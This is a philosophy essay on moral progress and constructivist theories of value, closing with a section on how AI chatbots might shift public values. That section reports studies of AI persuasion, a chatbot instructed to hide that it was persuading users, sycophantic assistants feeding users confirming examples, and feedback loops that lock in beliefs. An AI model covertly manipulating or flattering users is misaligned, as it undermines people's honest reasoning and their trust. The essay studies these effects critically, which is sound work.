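Kitcher is also probably not a pure proceduralist. According to Testini, he defines moral progress in the 2021 book as morality getting better at amplifying responsiveness. That standard is independent of the conversation, so the conversation would be an imperfect procedure, which we should use because it tends to make people more responsive. The later draft supports this reading. There Kitcher calls a method objective if it suits the problem it has to solve, and he argues that his three constraints suit the problem of limited responsiveness. This explains why he chose these constraints and not, say, the rules of a lottery. But then the fairness of the procedure doesn't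 make its outcome progress, and he again has to explain why greater responsiveness should matter to people who do well without it.

Lane remains hopeful about pure procedures. He points out that people can make some things true by acting together. A banknote is money, and two people are married, because many people keep the relevant institutions going. If morality is a joint project like these, a procedure might create new moral facts instead of discovering them. But slavery was an institution too. In Virginia in 1800, it was a fact that some people were other people's property, and the courts enforced it just as they enforced marriages. A joint project can evidently create a status that nobody should have, so something must distinguish the facts we ought to create from the rest. Lane would rely on the procedure to make this distinction, but he hasn't yet shown how it could.

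### Can anyone know that a change would last for ever?

Nobody can observe an endless series of conversations, and the ones in actual history weren't ideal. Slavery survived for thousands of years largely because the people with most reason to object had no say, so by Kitcher's criterion its long survival doesn't count in its favor.

The later draft makes the criterion easier to use. Kitcher distinguishes weak justification, which a judgment has if an ideal conversation would endorse it, from strong justification, which it has if such conversations would go on endorsing it indefinitely. He also lets us treat justification as growing stronger the longer the endorsements continue, so people today can have some justification for calling a change progress without waiting for history to end.

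But surviving a long run of reviews is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each review of a change has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of reversing it. The change then has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 reviews (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). Its chance of surviving 10,000 is only about 1 in 22,000, and this falls towards zero as the reviews continue. Surviving a hundred reviews therefore doesn't show whether people would keep the change for ever or almost certainly undo it eventually. A small, constant risk of reversal is plausible, since the values of well-informed and sympathetic people might still drift from one generation to the next.

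A change has a real chance of lasting for ever only if the risk of reversal shrinks quickly over time. Lane describes one way this might happen. People build further changes on an earlier one until they can hardly imagine questioning it, and it becomes one of the examples from which others learn what "moral progress" means. He thinks this may be why we now find it almost unintelligible to deny that abolition was progress.

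That could well explain our confidence, but it would explain confidence in bad changes equally well. The valley's ideal of the dutiful daughter may be secure for this reason. Here the retention criterion has the same weakness as the later-standpoint test, because the people who judge a change have grown up with its results. Kitcher's constraints help where someone affected still objects, since later judges then have to listen, but they help much less where everyone has learned to accept the result.

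The rules of the conversation may change as well. Kitcher expects people to improve them through experience, as scientists have improved their methods. We would then have to predict what people would say under rules that nobody has yet thought of. Kitcher counts a new rule as an improvement if it helps people solve moral problems more successfully, so this test again relies on his account of what those problems are.

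### Could a view that lasts for ever be wrong?

If being right consists in surviving every fair review, a view that would survive them all cannot be wrong. Andy Egan raised a similar problem for Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism, which aims to show that non-cognitivists can still speak of moral truth and error. Blackburn understands the thought "I might be wrong" as a worry that some improvement in my outlook, such as better information, would lead me to give up my view.

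Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, grants that Blackburn's account of error explains a good deal of ordinary doubt. On that account, a view of mine can be mistaken only if some improvement would lead me to abandon it. Egan then considers a view so stable that no improvement would lead me to abandon it. If the view is mine, it can't be mistaken, yet I can still think that other people's most stable views are mistaken. I therefore have to regard myself as immune to a kind of error that everyone else can make.

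In *Truth and a Priori Possibility* (2009), Blackburn denies that quasi-realism commits him to this difference between himself and others. In *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, Ridge defends quasi-realism by explaining doubts about oneself differently, so that a person can think one of her views is stable and still think it might be wrong. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) treats Egan's charge as an accusation of smugness and argues that it becomes less worrying once we consider what kind of vice smugness is.

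The test in Kitcher's criterion is a conversation among everyone affected. My firmest convictions could fail it as easily as anyone else's, so the criterion doesn't produce Egan's difference between oneself and others. This gives Kitcher an advantage over Street in the case of the third Alex. He can say that Alex's racism was mistaken however stable it was, because Alex's Black neighbours would have taken part in the conversation and would never have endorsed that racism.

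On Kitcher's view, the verdict that all of us together would reach and never revise cannot be fundamentally mistaken. Realists will think that even this verdict could be wrong. Most constructivists can accept Kitcher's view, since they deny that any moral truths are beyond the reach of every kind of scrutiny. His view also leaves actual societies plenty of room for error, because no society has ever met the three constraints.

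The criterion is harder to accept in the case of the valley. It implies that the daughters' role is not a moral mistake if they would accept it at every future review. Someone who feels sure that the role is a mistake can be right only if the reviews went wrong, perhaps because people overlooked a fact or never properly tried the alternatives. Kitcher can always suggest that this happened. But if he suggests it only when he dislikes the verdict, he is using his own values to decide whether people followed the procedure correctly.

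## Do procedural accounts assume the values they are meant to justify?

People can bring their own values into a procedure when they write its rules, as well as when they judge its verdicts. That would be a problem for philosophers who use procedures to avoid judging a moral change by values the change itself helped to spread. John Newton, who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the early 1750s. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious and had no moral scruples about the trade, and he came to look back on it in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. Most people today agree with the older Newton, but partly because abolition helped to spread the values they judge him by, so their agreement is poor evidence that abolition was progress.

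The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who opens a lecture on abolition with Newton's story, looks for a way to know, without begging the question, that our morals have improved. Besides pointing out that Newton, as a young captain, disagreed with us, we need what Bernard Williams called a theory of error, which explains how earlier people went wrong and why later ones see better.

### Judging methods instead of results

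Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging a change in norms by the process that produced it. If people changed their norms through learning or discovery, she argues, we have reason to believe the new norms are better. Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, explain this approach by comparing it with medicine. A doctor who cites her patients' recovery as evidence that a drug works may have chosen patients who would have recovered anyway, or overlooked side effects that take years to appear. We have more reason to believe her if she ran a double-blind trial, in which neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the drug, and then followed the patients for a long time. We can tell that the trial is the better method before we see its result, because it guards against mistakes we already know people make.

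Anderson thinks that moral inquiry also goes wrong in recognisable ways. In what she calls authoritarian moral inquiry, a powerful group settles moral questions and keeps everyone else out of the discussion. In the slaveholding American South, for example, the law generally barred Black people from testifying against whites. Such a group can ignore inconvenient complaints or make the people complaining sound unreasonable. It can also impose its own views so widely that it mistakes them for common sense. The slaveholders' confidence that slavery was acceptable is therefore weak evidence that it was, because they had shut out the objections of the people they enslaved.

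Anderson's other method is the experiment in living, in which people try out a different practice and learn from the results. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she treats the years after slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as such experiments. Each society tried out systems of free labour, and the freed people's struggles over the terms helped shape what everyone understood by freedom. Anderson argues that an experiment is more likely to correct people's biases when everyone it affects can help set it up and interpret it.

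Jamaica shows why the interpretation matters. Once the apprenticeships ended in 1838, many freed people left the plantations, or worked fewer hours on them, to farm their own land. Sugar production fell sharply, and planters said that emancipation had failed. A family that now grew its own food, and that no owner could split up, had good reason to call emancipation a success. Both sides could agree on how much sugar the island produced and still disagree about whether sugar was the right thing to measure. This problem seldom arises in drug trials, because doctors and patients usually agree that the aim is to make the patients well. Anderson answers that an accurate assessment has to include the harms and benefits to everyone affected.

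### Who is entitled to an equal hearing?

Blunden and Lane object to what this answer takes for granted. They sympathise with Anderson, and with Kitcher, whose democratic contractualism also calls for an equal and sympathetic hearing, but they think that both have smuggled in a moral principle under the name of good method. Slightly filled in, their argument runs:

1. Anderson and Kitcher want to justify judgments of progress by the method that produced a change, without assuming that any particular moral view is true.
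2. They call an inquiry biased if it does not give equal weight to the perspectives of everyone affected.
3. It is a bias to give someone less weight only if she is entitled to equal weight, and Anderson and Kitcher think that she is entitled to it as a human being.
4. This is moral universalism, the view that all human beings have equal moral standing simply as human beings.
5. Moral universalism is itself a particular moral view, which became widespread only recently and which many people still reject.
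6. So Anderson and Kitcher do assume a moral view, and they cannot use their method to show that its spread was progress.

Universalism allows parents to do more for their own children than for strangers, as long as they respect what they owe strangers. A mother wrongs nobody by saving for her daughter's education, but if she is an official and gives her daughter a public post, she may wrong the other candidates.

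Even so, people have disagreed about universalism for most of history. Blunden and Lane cite the historian Siep Stuurman, who writes that the inferiority of the stranger once seemed self-evident. They also cite a survey of about 64,000 people in 60 countries, which found wide differences in how far people think their obligations extend equally to everyone. A slaveholder would dispute Anderson's conclusion that "the key to moral insight is receptiveness to others in their full humanity".

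Anderson could reply that listening to the people a practice affects is good method, whatever their moral standing, because they know most about it. Enslaved people did know things about slavery that their owners did not. But a person can collect all this information without giving any weight to the people who provide it. A vet testing a drug on cattle may record their symptoms as carefully as a doctor would, while caring only about how much milk the farmer can sell.

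A better reply is that Anderson doesn't need full equality for the clearest cases. Suppose that emancipation on an invented island takes 10 units of well-being from each of 1,000 planters and gives 5 to each of 30,000 freed people. If everyone counts equally, the total gain is 150,000 and the total loss is 10,000. Someone who thinks Africans inferior should still conclude that emancipation was an improvement, provided he counts a freed person for more than a fifteenth as much as a planter. Anderson's assumption can therefore be much weaker, but it is still a moral one, because a planter who gives the freed people no weight has made no mistake in his arithmetic or his observations.

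### What universalism does for strangers

Blunden and Lane try to repair the account by explaining what universalism is good for. They use pragmatic genealogy, which traces how people came to have a concept and shows what need it serves. Hopster had already suggested that norms of equal respect spread because they help large societies cooperate. Blunden and Lane think this is too simple, because clans and tribes can also support large-scale cooperation while teaching their members to distrust outsiders. The 60-country survey found less universalism where kinship networks were tighter.

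In their view, universalist norms spread in western Europe because the old kin groups there slowly broke up, which was unusual. The Catholic Church caused this when it began, in the fifth century, to forbid marriage between cousins and other relatives. More people then lived and traded among strangers, and could no longer rely on relatives to vouch for a partner or punish a cheat. Someone who treated strangers as moral equals looked trustworthy, so others were more willing to deal with her.

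Blunden and Lane cite as evidence a study of 74 countries, which found that those with a history of more intensive kinship tend to be poorer. The rank correlation was moderate (−0.37) and remained when the researchers controlled for a wide range of geographical, cultural and ecological differences. This supports the claim that strangers cooperate better where clans are weak. It is less direct evidence about universalism, since a country could have weak clans and reliable courts even if few of its people believed that all human beings have equal standing.

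According to the genealogy, universalist norms work best when people do not follow them for the sake of the benefits. Someone who treats strangers fairly only for personal gain is a risky partner, because they may one day gain more by cheating. People are safer with someone who thinks cheating a stranger is wrong in itself. Similarly, friends are very useful, but a person who values them only for their usefulness will probably have few.

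Once people professed equality, those who wanted to keep dominating others needed excuses. Stuurman finds four main kinds in Enlightenment Europe. Some writers claimed that unequal institutions were more productive, and others that nature had made men and women for different roles. Theories of race divided humanity into higher and lower groups, and theories of history placed some peoples at an earlier stage of development. François Poulain de la Barre, a seventeenth-century follower of Descartes, had already accused defenders of male supremacy of mistaking custom for nature.

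Blunden and Lane think Anderson's and Kitcher's methods are well suited to exposing such excuses. Among people who accept equal standing, a biased or untested argument for treating some of them worse is a mistake, and they learn something by rejecting it. Such a society can make progress by its own standards when it discovers that women are capable of the work it had closed to them.

### Correct or only useful?

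Even if the genealogy is true, it seems to show only that universalism is useful. Blunden and Lane agree that they have not given it a moral justification. They call their argument a vindication, which should restore the confidence of people who already believe in equal standing and depend on cooperation with strangers, but have begun to have doubts. In their closing section, they compare universalism to what Wittgenstein called hinges, the propositions that people must leave unquestioned in order to question others. On this view, universalism is neither morally justified nor unjustified, because it belongs to the framework in which people in large modern societies justify their other moral claims. Blunden and Lane think this framework is preferable to the alternatives because it serves needs that are likely to last.

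This candid answer may well reassure the people it is meant for, but it helps less with the question of moral progress. People who lived in clans had other ways to cooperate, so the genealogy does not imply that they were mistaken to think strangers inferior. The rise of universalism then looks like an adaptation to new conditions, and if people ever stopped depending on strangers, the genealogy would no longer vindicate it.

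The genealogy also leaves it unclear why useful norms should cover everyone. In the eighteenth century, British merchants, lenders and insurers who had never met one another cooperated successfully in the slave trade. Blunden and Lane point out that people who profess a principle and then make exceptions look like hypocrites and lose others' trust. Quaker merchants, who had a reputation for honest dealing, were prominent among the early abolitionists. But Blunden and Lane also say that a persuasive excuse can protect people from seeming hypocritical, and theories of race provided one for a long time. Anderson's methods can show that these theories were false, but they give no reason to change their mind to someone who never accepted equality and so never needed an excuse.

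The usefulness of a commitment is also an odd reason to hold it for its own sake. A man who learns that happily married people live longer has a reason to wish he loved his wife, but not the kind of reason that could make him love her. Blunden and Lane can answer that their readers already have the commitment and only need to stop doubting it. But the third Alex, a racist at heart, does not have it. He could learn from the genealogy that he benefits when other people are universalists and when he appears to be one.

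### Jaeggi on learning and blocked learning

Rahel Jaeggi, a philosopher in the Frankfurt School tradition, tries to avoid starting from a list of values by defining progress as a kind of learning. *Précis* (Jaeggi, 2025) summarises the account she gives in her book *Progress and Regression*. Progress in her sense concerns how a society changes, not what it ends up with. A society progresses when it works through its crises and accumulates experience from them, and it regresses when something systematically blocks this learning. Jaeggi says that if she woke up one morning able to fly, it would be strange to claim she had made progress in flying, because she would have learned nothing.

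Progress also requires more than solving a problem. In Jaeggi's example, a drought leaves a farming society without food, and she calls the resulting hunger a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still builds no storehouses, it also has a second-order problem, because something in its institutions or beliefs prevents it from dealing with hunger. Progress happens only when people overcome second-order problems, which Jaeggi describes as having learned to learn.

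Like Kitcher, Jaeggi puts progress before the good, and thinks that we find out what is good by making progress. She also has a political motive, because Europeans have often used the idea of progress to treat other peoples as backward and to justify ruling them. If progress is a way of learning, different societies can progress along different paths, and none has to imitate Europe.

In a 2025 paper on Jaeggi's book in the journal *Analyse & Kritik*, Sauer argues that learning of this kind is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral progress. To show that it is not sufficient, he cites the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, where senior Nazi officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. The officials used what they had learned from experience to solve what they regarded as a problem. To show that it is not necessary, he cites the banning of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe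 birth defects in thousands of children. Sauer thinks the ban made things better without enriching anyone's capacity to solve problems.

Jaeggi did not reply to him in the same issue, which according to its *Frontmatter* (2025) contains her précis and seven commentaries. But the précis suggests what she could say about Wannsee. She writes that making a broken arrangement work again is not enough, since regressive solutions could do that too, and she gives Europe's turn to fascism as an example of regression. The officials at Wannsee belonged to a regime that had silenced its victims and critics, and hardly anyone in it could safely ask whether the supposed problem was real. Jaeggi could call this blocked learning, however efficient the officials became.

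The thalidomide example is weaker than Sauer thinks, because the disaster did teach governments how to learn. In 1962, the United States began to require drug companies to prove in well-controlled studies that new drugs worked. Sauer can still say that the ban would have been an improvement without any such reform. Jaeggi can agree but decline to call the ban alone progress, because she holds that being a change for the better is necessary for progress but not sufficient. They then disagree mainly about the word "progress". But Jaeggi still needs some way to say which changes are for the better. She thinks that "progress" is like "cruelty", a word whose descriptive and evaluative meanings are inseparable, so a good enough description of the learning would already show whether the change was an improvement.

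In *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, another of the commentaries, Fuerstein (2025) doubts that Jaeggi can describe the learning without relying on values from outside the process. Supporters of far-right parties in Germany and the United States say that experience has taught them that mass immigration erodes social unity. Fuerstein agrees with Jaeggi that they have unlearned something, but his reasons for thinking so are that they are wrong about the facts and wrong morally. Jaeggi says that such movements deny reality, for example by insisting that traditional gender roles are natural. Fuerstein answers that a person could admit that these roles are not natural and still think it better to live by them.

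Jaeggi's account has the same difficulty with Wannsee. Most of the officials probably believed lies about the Jews, and she can count those beliefs as failures to learn. But suppose one official believed none of the lies and did not care what happened to the victims. Jaeggi can say that he too failed to learn only if she holds that the victims' experience should have mattered to him. That brings her very close to the universalism that Blunden and Lane found in Anderson.

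### Admitting the values openly

If an account of progress will rely on moral values anyway, a philosopher can state them at the start. Buchanan and Powell do this when they assume a broadly liberal morality and, on that basis, call it progress that some societies stopped condemning harmless behaviour. Sauer shares their outlook but understands why readers who don't would be dissatisfied. He thinks that some such judgment is unavoidable and that Jaeggi's account also involves one, because under it a society that has learned less has progressed less. He adds that ranking societies does not justify conquering them.

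Fuerstein develops this option from the American pragmatist John Dewey. On his reading of Dewey, a social problem begins when people feel that something is wrong with the way they live, and a change is progress if it makes them more deeply satisfied with the social order. Satisfaction is deep when it rests on good information, careful thought and sympathy with other people. In the twentieth century, for example, city life and new kinds of work gave many women ambitions that the old gender roles frustrated. The women's movement helped them explain and justify what they wanted, and later reforms removed some of the frustration. White nationalists feel frustrated too, but Fuerstein hypothesizes, following Dewey, that their demands would not survive a sympathetic conversation among equals. For Dewey, such a conversation matters because it helps to produce lasting satisfaction for everyone, not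 because it defines progress.

Fuerstein acknowledges that this account relies on equality, freedom, democracy and scientific standards of evidence. He accepts that, by Dewey's standard, Pakistan does worse than Sweden in its treatment of women, and he expects many such comparisons to favour Western countries. He calls this "weak hegemony", a ranking without the violence and theft of colonial rule. He suspects that no useful theory can avoid it, because any theory strong enough to support clear verdicts within one society will also support comparisons between that society and others.

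Wilkinson (2025), in *On Progress*, likewise rejects the accounts of Jaeggi and Kitcher, but he builds on the work of the critical theorist Amy Allen. Allen thinks people can be firmly committed to values such as equality while accepting that only their own historical context justifies those values. This position is more modest than Fuerstein's, but it makes it harder to say that slaveholders were mistaken. They had a historical context too, and whether they were mistaken depends on whether that context already contained the value by which we condemn them.

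Whether a theory that openly assumes values is still constructivist depends on what makes those values correct. A theory that starts from equality and uses a procedure to work out the rest is a restricted constructivism, like Rawls's. If equality is correct whatever anyone values, the theory rests on moral realism. If equality is correct because every agent is committed to it, the theory holds only if Korsgaard's argument succeeds. If equality is correct only from the standpoint of people who accept it, the theory is Humean. It then cannot show that a slaveholder who rejected equality was mistaken, just as Street's theory cannot show that the third Alex was.

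On the Humean version, calling abolition progress still means more than that people now approve of it. A society that adopts equality as its standard can find that its practices fall short, or that they are less equal than they were two generations ago. The standard also does not beg the question against everyone in the past. Newton held Sunday services for his crew, and his church taught that all human beings descended from the same parents and had souls to save. If he believed this, he already accepted much of the basis for later abolitionist arguments, and we can criticise his years in the slave trade by a standard that was partly his own.

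## How would a constructivist judge a shift in public values driven by AI?

Abolitionists spent decades changing minds like Newton's with sermons, pamphlets and petitions. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to AI chatbots every week, and some of those conversations change what they think. Chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on enormous collections of human writing to generate text. Whoever trains or instructs a model can make it produce arguments for almost any position. If conversations with chatbots changed what a whole society valued, a constructivist would have to judge whether the change was moral progress.

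### How far can a chatbot move people?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and the AI moved it a further 4.6 points.

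The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false.

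In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, four and a half months later, neither effect on giving was detectable. The AI's effect on opinions lasted slightly better. Among 2,782 people who answered again after five to ten months, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had vanished. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had reported that 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after one month.

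People can change their opinions without changing their values. A woman may come to support a tax because a chatbot tells her that it would raise more money than she thought, though she still cares about the same things. Donations are no better as evidence, because people can give more to a cause without valuing it more. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the conversations that changed attitudes most were no more likely than others to change behaviour. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), 576 American participants chose more sustainable products straight after talking to an animated AI character than after a text chat or no intervention. Of the 287 who returned two months later, those assigned to a beluga whale differed most clearly from the control group, but the researchers warn that a lasting effect on a shopping task need not mean an equal change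 in environmental beliefs.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, came closer to measuring values. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the person's rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average of the ratings the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. In the smaller group whose ratings it had tried to raise, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

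Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people answer the same question twice, which would produce this pattern without any persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule this out, but the sample is small. A participant might also judge the manager less harshly because she now imagines a better reason for the promotion, while caring about fairness as much as before. These experiments show that one conversation can shift particular judgments, mostly for a while. They don't show that a chatbot gave anyone a new standpoint, and they leave open what thousands of conversations might do.

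### Models that learn from the people they influence

Developers train models partly on people's preferences, so public values also influence AI. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to model this two-way influence over centuries. They worry that an AI trained on today's opinions will entrench today's moral blind spots, and they want AI systems to learn how morality has changed. They collected texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and trained two models on each century's texts to stand in for the people of that time. They then used each model's answers to a long questionnaire to describe its values with 19 numbers. In one test, an AI learns from the preferences of a historical stand-in, the stand-in learns from what the AI writes, and the process repeats century by century.

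The researchers score the result with what they call a measure of progress. For each of the nine centuries, they take the closest match between the stand-in's values and those of that century *or any later one*, and add up the nine results. If a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0, a stand-in that matched only the thirteenth century would score 1, because only the first comparison includes that century, while one that matched only the twenty-first would score 9, because every comparison includes it.

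The measure Qiu and colleagues use is the later-standpoint test in numerical form. They describe their approach as value-neutral because it assumes no direction of progress in advance, but if a society had begun with equality and ended with slavery, a stand-in would score best by accepting slavery early. Some of their algorithms also try to predict future values from past trends, with results they call exploratory. Better predictions would not help with this problem, because a value that wandered at random but with momentum would also be predictable.

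*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues 2025), a later paper with the same lead author, models the feedback mathematically. An assistant and its users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes her own measurements and tells the assistant what she believes. The assistant combines everyone's beliefs and reports back, and each user treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats her own opinion. Let λ₁ be the weight the assistant gives to each user's confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the assistant's. With *N* − 1 users, each pass from the users to the assistant and back multiplies the repeated confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. For 100 users and weights of 0.1, this is exactly 1. Above 1, the repetition keeps increasing confidence, and the group becomes certain of a false answer even though everyone keeps making honest measurements.

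The model works only if there is a true answer for people to find. A Humean constructivist can apply it to factual questions, such as how much a caged hen suffers, and to questions about what follows from one person's values, but not to whose starting values are correct, because she thinks that question has no answer.

The evidence that this happens outside the model is thin. Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small language model and had them consult an "authority" that took its views from them. On all four topics, opinions bunched near one extreme. They also studied a year of conversations between ChatGPT and 167,062 users. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downwards after each of three model updates. Over the whole period, though, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and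 colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Less variety also doesn't necessarily mean more agreement, because people can write about fewer subjects and still disagree about them.

### One outcome, three routes

Suppose the people of a country give a hen's suffering one twentieth of the weight they give the same suffering in a person. Fifteen years later they give it half as much weight as a person's, they have banned cages, and they pay more for eggs. AI assistants caused the change, in one of three ways.

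On the *facts* route, assistants answer questions about food accurately. They describe how hens live in cages and what hens do when they can choose, and they pass on testimony from farm workers whom few people had listened to. Users can check all of this information, and some do.

On the *framing* route, assistants put cheerful pictures of hens beside recipes and suggest affectionate phrases whenever someone writes about farming, but offer no new facts or arguments. This influence doesn't require an open attempt to persuade. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. A writing assistant that favoured one side shifted both what its users wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people who had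 first had a friendly chat changed their attitudes to eating habits more when a second AI agent appeared to be persuaded.

On the *feedback* route, nobody plans the shift in values. Users slightly prefer answers that are kind to animals, developers train the next model on those preferences, and users take its answers for independent advice. The weight the public gives to a hen's suffering rises by about 0.03 a year.

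The table gives each constructivist's verdict when we know how values changed but not exactly what people valued at the start. The functional view is that of Kitcher, who judges a change by how well it remedies altruism failures. On the procedural view used here, the standard is the process that actually took place, as it is in Rawls's account of gambling.

| View | Facts | Framing | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
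| Humean | Improvement for most people | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Kantian | Improvement, if animals count | Undetermined | Improvement, if animals count |
| Functional | Improvement, if animals count | Improvement, if people respond to what hens need | Improvement, if people respond to what hens need |
| Procedural | Improvement | Neither | Regression, if later inquiry suffers |

Humean constructivists ask whether people's old values, correctly applied, supported the change. Most people already object to causing pain for trivial reasons, so if learning the facts about cages changes their minds, their old values probably did support it. But a man who never cared about animal pain, and came to care only because the farm workers' stories moved him, is in the same position as the third Alex.

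If people on all three routes started with exactly the same values, a Humean would have to give all three changes the same verdict, because her test is whether the old values supported the change, and people can arrive by accident at what their values required. But we find out what people's values support partly by seeing how they respond to the facts, and nobody has given the facts to people on the framing and feedback routes. The verdict on those routes stays undetermined until someone does. People on the feedback route welcomed each small step, but that doesn't settle the verdict, because someone can approve of every step without approving of the whole change.

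Kantians have a fixed standard, so they first need to know whether it covers hens. If Korsgaard is right that it does, the ban on cages brings the country closer to the moral law whatever caused it; if she is wrong, the ban in itself is neither progress nor regression. On the framing route, a company secretly steers people by repetition and gives them no reason they could assess, so O'Neill's objection to deception seems to apply. The country then treats hens better and people worse, and the requirements of agency provide no way to weigh one against the other. On the feedback route, nobody deceives anyone at first, but a developer who discovered the loop and kept quiet would be deceiving people. Arruda might add that, on both routes, the country's law has improved more than its people have if they aren't moved by the right kind of judgment.

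On the functional view, the cause matters much less. Caged hens want to move about and nest, and people who ignored this now take account of it. Kitcher can call that an improvement, whichever route produced it, if animals are among those whose wishes people ought to respond to. Smith's point about animals is awkward here, because hens can't withdraw their cooperation. Anyone applying the functional view also has to count the farmers who lose their living and the poor families who pay more for food. People can also grow fond of hens without responding to what they need. Those who have only seen cheerful pictures might demand prettier barns when the hens need somewhere to nest.

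A procedural constructivist can approve of the facts route as long as farmers and shoppers are also heard and someone who knows about hens speaks for the hens. The framing route involves no deliberation, so the process doesn't count for or against its result. Kitcher, whose test is hypothetical, would have to leave this verdict open. The feedback route can be worse than no deliberation if it leaves people less able to deliberate later.

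### When the influence produces the approval

After fifteen years, people on all three routes think well of the change. Later approval was weak evidence of progress before chatbots, and AI makes it weaker, partly because people can't easily tell which route they took. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. A public that had heard false stories about cages would remember learning something, just as the public on the facts route does.

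The same difficulty affects attempts to detect bad influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, includes rules for deciding when an AI has distorted someone's value judgments. The rules exempt cases in which correcting a factual mistake changes a person's view, or in which an AI helps her put into words what she already valued. Both exemptions fit the earlier-standpoint test. The rules also exempt "genuine moral learning", in which the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents her values. That feeling belongs to the later standpoint, and she would also have it if an assistant had changed her values thoroughly enough.

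Widespread agreement also counts for less when it has a single source. If a million people reach the same view after consulting one assistant, we may have only one independent witness rather than something like a million. People don't have to be especially gullible to be influenced by an AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Working with a biased AI increased their own bias.

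An assistant that merely agrees with its users can also create false confidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who tells a chatbot what she suspects and gets back examples chosen to fit her suspicion. If she takes them for a fair sample, she becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth, even if her reasoning is faultless. This is also a problem for Hopster's standpoint-invariance. If one family of assistants has shaped most people's standpoints, a judgment could follow from nearly all of those standpoints because the assistants instilled it.

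Persistence is misleading for a similar reason. Suppose a conversation each month moves someone's opinion by 10 points, and 40 per cent of her total shift survives until the next conversation. Her shift just after each conversation settles at *s*, where *s* = 10 + 0.4*s*, or about 16.7 points. It could stay there for years and look like a firm conviction. If the conversations stopped, it would fall to 6.7 points after one month and about 1 point after three.

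The calculation is too simple. Decay seems to slow down over time, since about a seventh of the AI's effect survived for months in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. But the calculation shows how a value can last as long as exposure continues, without anyone having good reason to hold it. The retention criterion is open to the same objection if every review takes place among people who still use the assistants.

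### Disclosure, counter-arguments and a pause

The most obvious remedy is to tell people what is influencing them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, and those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated moved 13.1 points. The label probably failed because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to tell people only that. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal that it was trying to persuade them. They moved only 6.3 points and argued back more.

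Disclosure reduced the chatbot's estimated influence on all 60 policies, though it presumably had better arguments for some than for others, so disclosure did not separate good reasons from bad ones. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* concerns conversations about misconceptions. It reports that a model is less persuasive to people who think it is biased, which means a warning can protect false beliefs as well as true ones.

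All four kinds of constructivist can use disclosure, but in different ways. For a Humean, knowing the chatbot's instructions helps her judge how far to trust its claims. She can't assume that the half of the shift that disappears after disclosure is the half her values didn't support. A Kantian has the most direct reason to insist on disclosure, because someone who hides his purpose takes away the other person's chance to reason about it. A fair procedure also requires disclosure if its participants must be well informed. A functional constructivist should insist on it only if it makes people more responsive. If a warning led the public to ignore true reports about hens, he would have a reason to drop it, but the Kantian would not.

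On the feedback route, people would need to know where an opinion came from, since there is no hidden purpose to disclose. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulates a loop in which an AI's reports, and human repetitions of them, keep returning without any new evidence. Training models to track where reports came from reduced several measures of error by an average of 65 to 91 per cent. These results concern models and simulated people, and real users might ignore a note saying that an assistant's opinion partly repeats their own.

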